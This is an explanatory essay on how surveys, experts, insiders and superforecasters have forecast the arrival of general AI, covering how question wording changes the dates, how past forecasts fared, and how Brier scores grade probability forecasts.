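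| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | 1 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

In the small Cybernews poll, more than half of the researchers (52.4%) thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. If none of those people thought AGI already existed, at least 18% of all respondents must have expected both the breakthrough and AGI within five years. Like Alexander, these respondents don't treat the need for a new approach as a reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

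### How the wording changes the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The first forecast combines answers from 1,714 researchers and the second from 774. The survey assigned most questions at random, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap between the dates.

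Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point to differences in how they asked the two questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last that machines could replace.

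This could change the answer a great deal, because someone who reads "every task" may picture typical tasks, such as writing a report or booking a flight, while someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job she knows has to allow time for that one too. Automating all of many jobs also takes longer than most people would guess from any single job. If each of ten hard occupations has an independent 90% chance of being automatable by some year, the chance that all ten will be is only 35% (0.9¹⁰). One person could therefore answer the two questions with different dates in good faith.

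The form in which researchers gave their answers also affected their forecasts. Half named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that machines would succeed within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date for machines being able to do every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

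Grace and colleagues combined the forecasts by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. Fitting and averaging the curves both require judgement, as AI Impacts points out. Suppose three researchers put the chance of general AI by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the combined date is 2040, although two of the three think it will probably come later.

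An ordinary median can hide just as much disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the Institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance of a solution at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Across all the panel's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

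Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids some of these problems. These are the 50% dates from AI Impacts' four surveys:

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Both dates have become much earlier since 2022, but they are still more than 50 years apart. However, in the more recent surveys that Grace and colleagues describe, researchers gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that the 2016 survey covered.

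Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 took part, compared with 15% in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitations didn't mention AI risk, and that the organisers paid participants so that the survey would not attract only those with strong opinions. It also says that researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to answer and tended to expect general AI sooner. Portfolio adds that the survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Both gaps would make the survey's predicted dates for general AI too late. But people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in the field and answer surveys about it, which would make the dates too early.

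### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known failed forecasts were much too optimistic. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's.

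The expected date for general AI has stayed roughly the same for more than a decade, so recent surveys don't fit the joke that it is always 20 years away. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 with a median between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts' latest date for every task, 2042, is in the same range, though the definitions differ.

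More recent forecasts about AI have mostly been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad that it achieved in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Many other surprises followed. One alone would prove little, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen.

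Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives these examples:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
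| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most but still far too low, which he attributes to two mistakes. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, although on a steady exponential trend it takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. After five doublings, a score of 2% reaches 64%, whereas adding two points each time would bring it to only 12%.

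The Institute's panel made a similar forecast in the spring of 2026. When the survey began, METR's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months, but not to reach eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight by the middle of 2030 would mean doubling about every 34 months, so the two answers together imply a sharp slowdown.

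On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would pass eight hours around November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had already concluded from recent test results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

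Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. Todd reports that the researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Alpoge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis less than two years after the survey, though a proof with a human partner may not meet the survey's wording. The 2054 date is also odd because the same survey expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2042. Such an AI could still need years to solve a problem that people have never solved, but 12 years is a long time.

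Most of the surprises in these results came from tests, mathematics and revenue, so they don't show that forecasts of general AI are too late by the same amount. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. He had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that others were too cautious, although he judges his own forecasts harshly.

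AI progress has been slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, but revenue has been higher. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace at first, and later at about 75%. Todd cites an update that gives 70–90%. At a constant 65%, an event two years into the scenario would take about three years and one month, and at 90% about two years and three months. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

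Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. For example, a forecaster might give general AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, because her probabilities add up to 50% only at the end of that year. If general AI arrives in 2029, her forecast was a good one, even if people remember it as "2027".

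Metaculus' dates have moved both earlier and later. Grace and colleagues report that its median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In July 2026 the date for the harder question was October 2032, although AI test scores had risen enormously. Even if both figures refer to the same question, Metaculus users may not have become more pessimistic. If they believe that each year brings a 10% chance of general AI, the median wait is always about six and a half years, so the date moves back a year for every year that passes without general AI. The harder question's model car requirement may also keep its date later.

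### Insiders, outsiders and trend lines

People inside AI companies see some systems, such as the unreleased model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, before the public does. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, gives a harsher verdict on high-profile public predictions. Only one of the five it had graded by September 2026 had come true. Amodei wrongly predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Anthropic put the figure for its own code at just over 80% in May 2026, so the change went in the direction he predicted, but more slowly. Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was further off. With only five predictions, chosen because they were high-profile, the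 list can't show how accurate insiders usually are.

Insiders also have reasons to exaggerate. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that companies may make some of their grandest claims "with at least one eye on marketing". *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that Hassabis acknowledged using some urgent language for a different reason, to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

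Hassabis's forecast for AGI has moved later and then earlier. He gave three to five years in January 2025, five to ten in December 2025, about 2030 in May 2026, and two to three years in October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. His definition of AGI is demanding, since he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and test whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

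Ordinary employees at Anthropic are also more optimistic than the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

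Access to better models may explain part of this difference, and so may the work that people at AI companies do. Many of them write software, which AI does unusually well, and they would be wrong to assume that a nurse's or a sales manager's work will change as quickly. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, even though outsiders usually have less to gain from a particular answer and superforecasters have shown that they can predict political events. Expecting little to change may work well when forecasting governments and borders but badly for a technology that is improving exponentially. Superforecasters have begun to raise their expectations. In 2025, their most common view was that AI's impact by 2040 would make it a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. By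 spring 2026, the most common view had become a "technology of the century", like electricity. They also expected METR's 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

Extending the faster trend since 2024 would have been more accurate than most of the forecasts Todd examined, including many of his own. This method requires no inside knowledge and leaves little room for wishful thinking. But, as with time horizons, someone still has to decide what level counts as general AI.

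That decision can change the answer greatly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a model by Epoch AI that extends past trends to predict transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model's median is 2036, though Epoch doesn't present this as its overall view. Grace and colleagues list other models with medians of 2052, 2064, after 2100 and after 3000, so results vary more between models than between surveys.

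Recent experience suggests that the best way to predict AI test scores a year or two ahead is to extend current trends. The next best is to take insiders' forecasts and assume somewhat later dates. Neither method has a comparable record on the harder question of when AI will be able to do nearly all intellectual work.

### What a probability by a date commits a forecaster to

The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that nobody can score this because the report doesn't define AGI. The report's other predictions are easier to check. It graded two of its ten predictions from the previous year as true, five as partly true and three as failed.

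A forecast of a 50% chance of general AI by 2042 commits the forecaster to less than its definition and date suggest. If 2042 passes without general AI, she has seen an outcome she considered as likely as not. The same outcome would be much stronger evidence against a forecast of 95%.

The Brier score makes this difference precise. It is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For the mathematical olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

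The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the true chance is *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. She can't improve it, on average, by exaggerating to attract attention or by staying close to what others think.

A forecast of slow progress can score well because its deadline is distant. If Claude's part in proving the Riemann Hypothesis counts, the Institute's experts score a respectable 0.16 for their 60% chance of a Millennium Prize success by 2040, even though the success came 14 years before that deadline. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of such a success by December 2027, and he scores 0.86 if the proof counts there too. His score is much worse partly because his question had an earlier deadline. Forecasters who give probabilities for several dates make it easier to tell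 whether they expected progress too early or too late.

One of the first big tests will be the AI Futures Project's forecast, which gives a 35–65% chance that an AI matching top experts will exist by the end of 2027. If no such AI exists by then, a forecast of 35% scores 0.12 and one of 65% scores 0.42. If one does exist, the scores are reversed. But a single result can't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are generally sound, because events with a 65% chance fail to happen about a third of the time.

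General AI can arrive only once, if its arrival has a date at all, so forecasters have to build their track records on other questions. Questions about AI test scores are the easiest to use, but they favour people who are good at predicting test scores. Forecasters could instead estimate how likely it is that, by the end of 2027, AI agents will handle most of the work at a hundred randomly chosen accounting firms without human correction. Someone who expects general AI in 2028 should give a very different answer from someone who expects it in 2050, and they would have to wait only a year to score their answers.
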